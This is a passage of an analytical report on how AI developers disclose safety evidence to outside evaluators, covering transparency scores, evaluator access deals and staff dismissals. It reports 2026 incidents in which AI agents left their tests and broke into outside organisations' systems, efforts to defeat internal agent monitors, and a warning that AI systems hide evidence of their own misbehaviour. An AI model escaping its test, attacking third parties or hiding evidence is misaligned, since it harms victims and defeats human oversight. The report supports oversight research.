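McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. An evaluator's report may therefore have prompted more disclosure. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just called for the whole industry to slow down, so it had other reasons to publish. It had already released a lot of internal data in September, while METR was at work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000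 of their decisions, and that roughly 6% of its research computing in one week of July went to safety.

### Comparisons between companies

After a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without permission, though not in a way that would be hard to stop. The companies could not block this finding.

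METR tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This restraint probably helped keep the companies in the pilot, but it also removed some of the pressure that drives unravelling. Because any company could leave without being named, outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company originally took part.

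Transparency ratings rank companies publicly. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, which scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, a decline that Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls significant.

The fall in scores is not good evidence that government testing crowded out company disclosure, although governments were testing models in both years. Much of the index covers matters that safety evaluators rarely test, such as where training data came from and how much energy a model uses, so a company could lose many points while publishing more safety evidence than before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also changed some of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek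 and xAI, which makes the two years harder to compare.

The scores also depend on how the researchers collected the information. For the 2024 index, developers prepared reports that disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without those points, the average score would have been about 41, close to the 2025 average of 40. In 2025, seven companies submitted reports and the researchers wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The similarity between the two averages may be a coincidence, because the indicators changed. But the 2024 figures suggest that companies will disclose quite a lot if somebody sends them a specific list of questions and publishes a score.

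OpenAI's dealings with METR support the same conclusion. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave updated answers to a questionnaire METR had written for the pilot a few months earlier. European banks behaved similarly after their stress tests.

The companies whose models governments test don't stand out in the index. IBM scored highest, with 95, although the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI submitted its own report for 2025, while the researchers prepared Anthropic's. xAI and Midjourney both scored 14, and Stanford HAI found that they shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Midjourney makes image generators, so its score is hard to compare fairly with that of a company whose models can write software.

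Stanford HAI concludes that companies' own priorities explain the scores better than industry-wide incentives do. That could be right, but incentives also differ between companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that the leading developers score in the middle because a very low score would hurt their reputation and a very high one would gain them little. If so, an evaluator might get the lowest-scoring companies to disclose the minimum without getting the others to disclose much more.

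Developers' descriptions of outside testing are of limited use for this comparison. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named the British and American institutes and three private groups as testers, and said it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Another developer said it used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. Readers cannot learn from either answer which findings the company left out.

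### When agents left the test

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems outside the tests they were undergoing. These incidents are useful evidence about disclosure because someone other than the developer could have noticed them.

| Incident | When an outsider knew | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); full reports on 26 August | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
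| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, from April onwards | No later than 30 July | No later than 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of outside testers' evaluations | Before 4 August | No later than 4 August | 4 August | OpenAI |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune. No evaluator was involved at that point. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, because Hugging Face was already investigating. METR and Redwood Research later added detail about what the agents had done, but only after OpenAI gave them access.

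Outside testers knew about the August incidents first. OpenAI (2026) credited two of its testing partners with identifying them, and attributed them to the test setup combined with the models' growing abilities. An evaluator that runs a test has its own record of what happened, so the developer has little to gain by hiding an incident. But evaluators that run tests can also cause incidents. METR (2026) checked its past evaluations and, by the end of August, had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them.

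Of the three disclosures, Anthropic's is the most interesting because it may have revealed breaches that nobody else had noticed, though one of the three organisations may have already spotted the intrusion. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Anthropic made its disclosure two weeks after Hugging Face, when every developer had good reason to search its own logs and to expect that others would be looking. Fear of discovery may therefore have encouraged Anthropic to disclose, but that fear would have come from somebody else's incident rather than from an evaluator.

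Three cases provide very little evidence about how often developers stay silent. The public would know about four incidents in a year if only four occurred and developers disclosed them all, but also if forty occurred, outsiders noticed four, and developers confirmed only those.

Knowing whether a developer or an outsider reported a finding first helps a little in judging the developer's candour. The best sign of candour is a disclosure that nobody else could have made, since a developer that only confirms outsiders' findings would never make one. But such disclosures are hard to identify, because an outsider who knew and said nothing looks the same as one who didn't know.

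Incidents that stay inside a company are even less visible, because no outside victim can complain. The developer may not know about them either. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic in March trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring agents, and did the same at OpenAI in October with a Redwood Research employee. They found new vulnerabilities both times. A company with a gap in its monitoring can miss incidents and honestly report none, so a regulator may learn more from an outsider who finds the gap than from one who asks for the incident log.

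### Access granted and withdrawn

Anthropic disclosed in a post of 31 August that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations after its models' breaches. If outside tests might let a model attack real companies, pausing them while everyone involved improves the safeguards is a sensible precaution. A researcher who measured openness by the number of outside tests would record the pause as a setback, even though access can fall for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

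The direction reversed two weeks later, on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The White House accord at the end of the month contained a looser commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators and the companies told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend, so better access won't settle every question.

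Negotiations followed. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. In October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, which Mowshowitz examines in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms vary a good deal:

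| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
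| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. But the agreement covers only that run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey.

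Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal chat, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An outsider would probably learn about an abandoned test or an ignored warning from staff conversations, which a company could keep private even if it gave generous access to its models.

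Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Formal confirmation makes an employee's casual remark more reliable because the company has to stand behind it. The rule also lets OpenAI keep a remark from becoming public if Apollo can't establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits the conclusions.

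Disclosure depends on staff being willing to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

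Dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses, and outsiders can't check what the three shared. But the effect on the remaining staff's candour depends on what they believe, whoever is right. Redwood Research had only guessed that outside evaluators might make staff more guarded with one another. Here the reported fear is of how the employer will react to staff contact with evaluators. A company could reduce that fear by stating in writing what its staff are free to tell evaluators.

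Financial ties create a different problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR needs the companies' money less because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it still needs their permission for access.

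### Reasons for withholding

Developers give three main reasons for withholding evidence, and each is partly convincing. One is that some information could help criminals, which is a reason not to publish it but a weak reason to keep it from a regulator.

Security is a more serious objection to giving evidence to outsiders at all, since every extra copy is another target. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models in March, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that works on the developer's own equipment, as METR now does at Anthropic, avoids some of this risk but depends on the developer for its tools.

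Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with, because the same facts can be valuable to a rival and important for assessing risk. For example, how a company trained a model affects both how well the model works and how far anyone should trust its written reasoning. Reuters' sources described trade secrets as a major sticking point in the talks.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution, though they mention these less. Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR, and the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. A company that expects a lawsuit might have its lawyers lead the inquiry into an incident, which could prevent evaluators from seeing much of the record. A company could do this in good faith, since most companies would follow the same legal advice.

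Evaluators mostly accept that some information has to stay private, but they argue about who decides what to withhold and what the public is told. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These rules would make it harder for readers to mistake a limited review for a complete one, though they wouldn't reveal the withheld evidence.

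Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants more than this. She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Where standards exist, a reader can reasonably trust an auditor who reports that a company met them. Here, the evaluator is making a judgement that other experts might dispute, and they need the evidence to do so properly. For example, METR's own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration changed considerably with assumptions that outsiders can only partly check.

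Evaluators might resolve some of this disagreement by asking for an expiry date on every commercial redaction. A training method that gives a company an advantage now may be common knowledge a year later, whereas instructions for an attack could stay dangerous for much longer. The redacted material would be released too late to help a regulator decide about the model, but it would let other researchers check the evaluator's judgement. Developers would also know that researchers would eventually check their reasons for withholding something.
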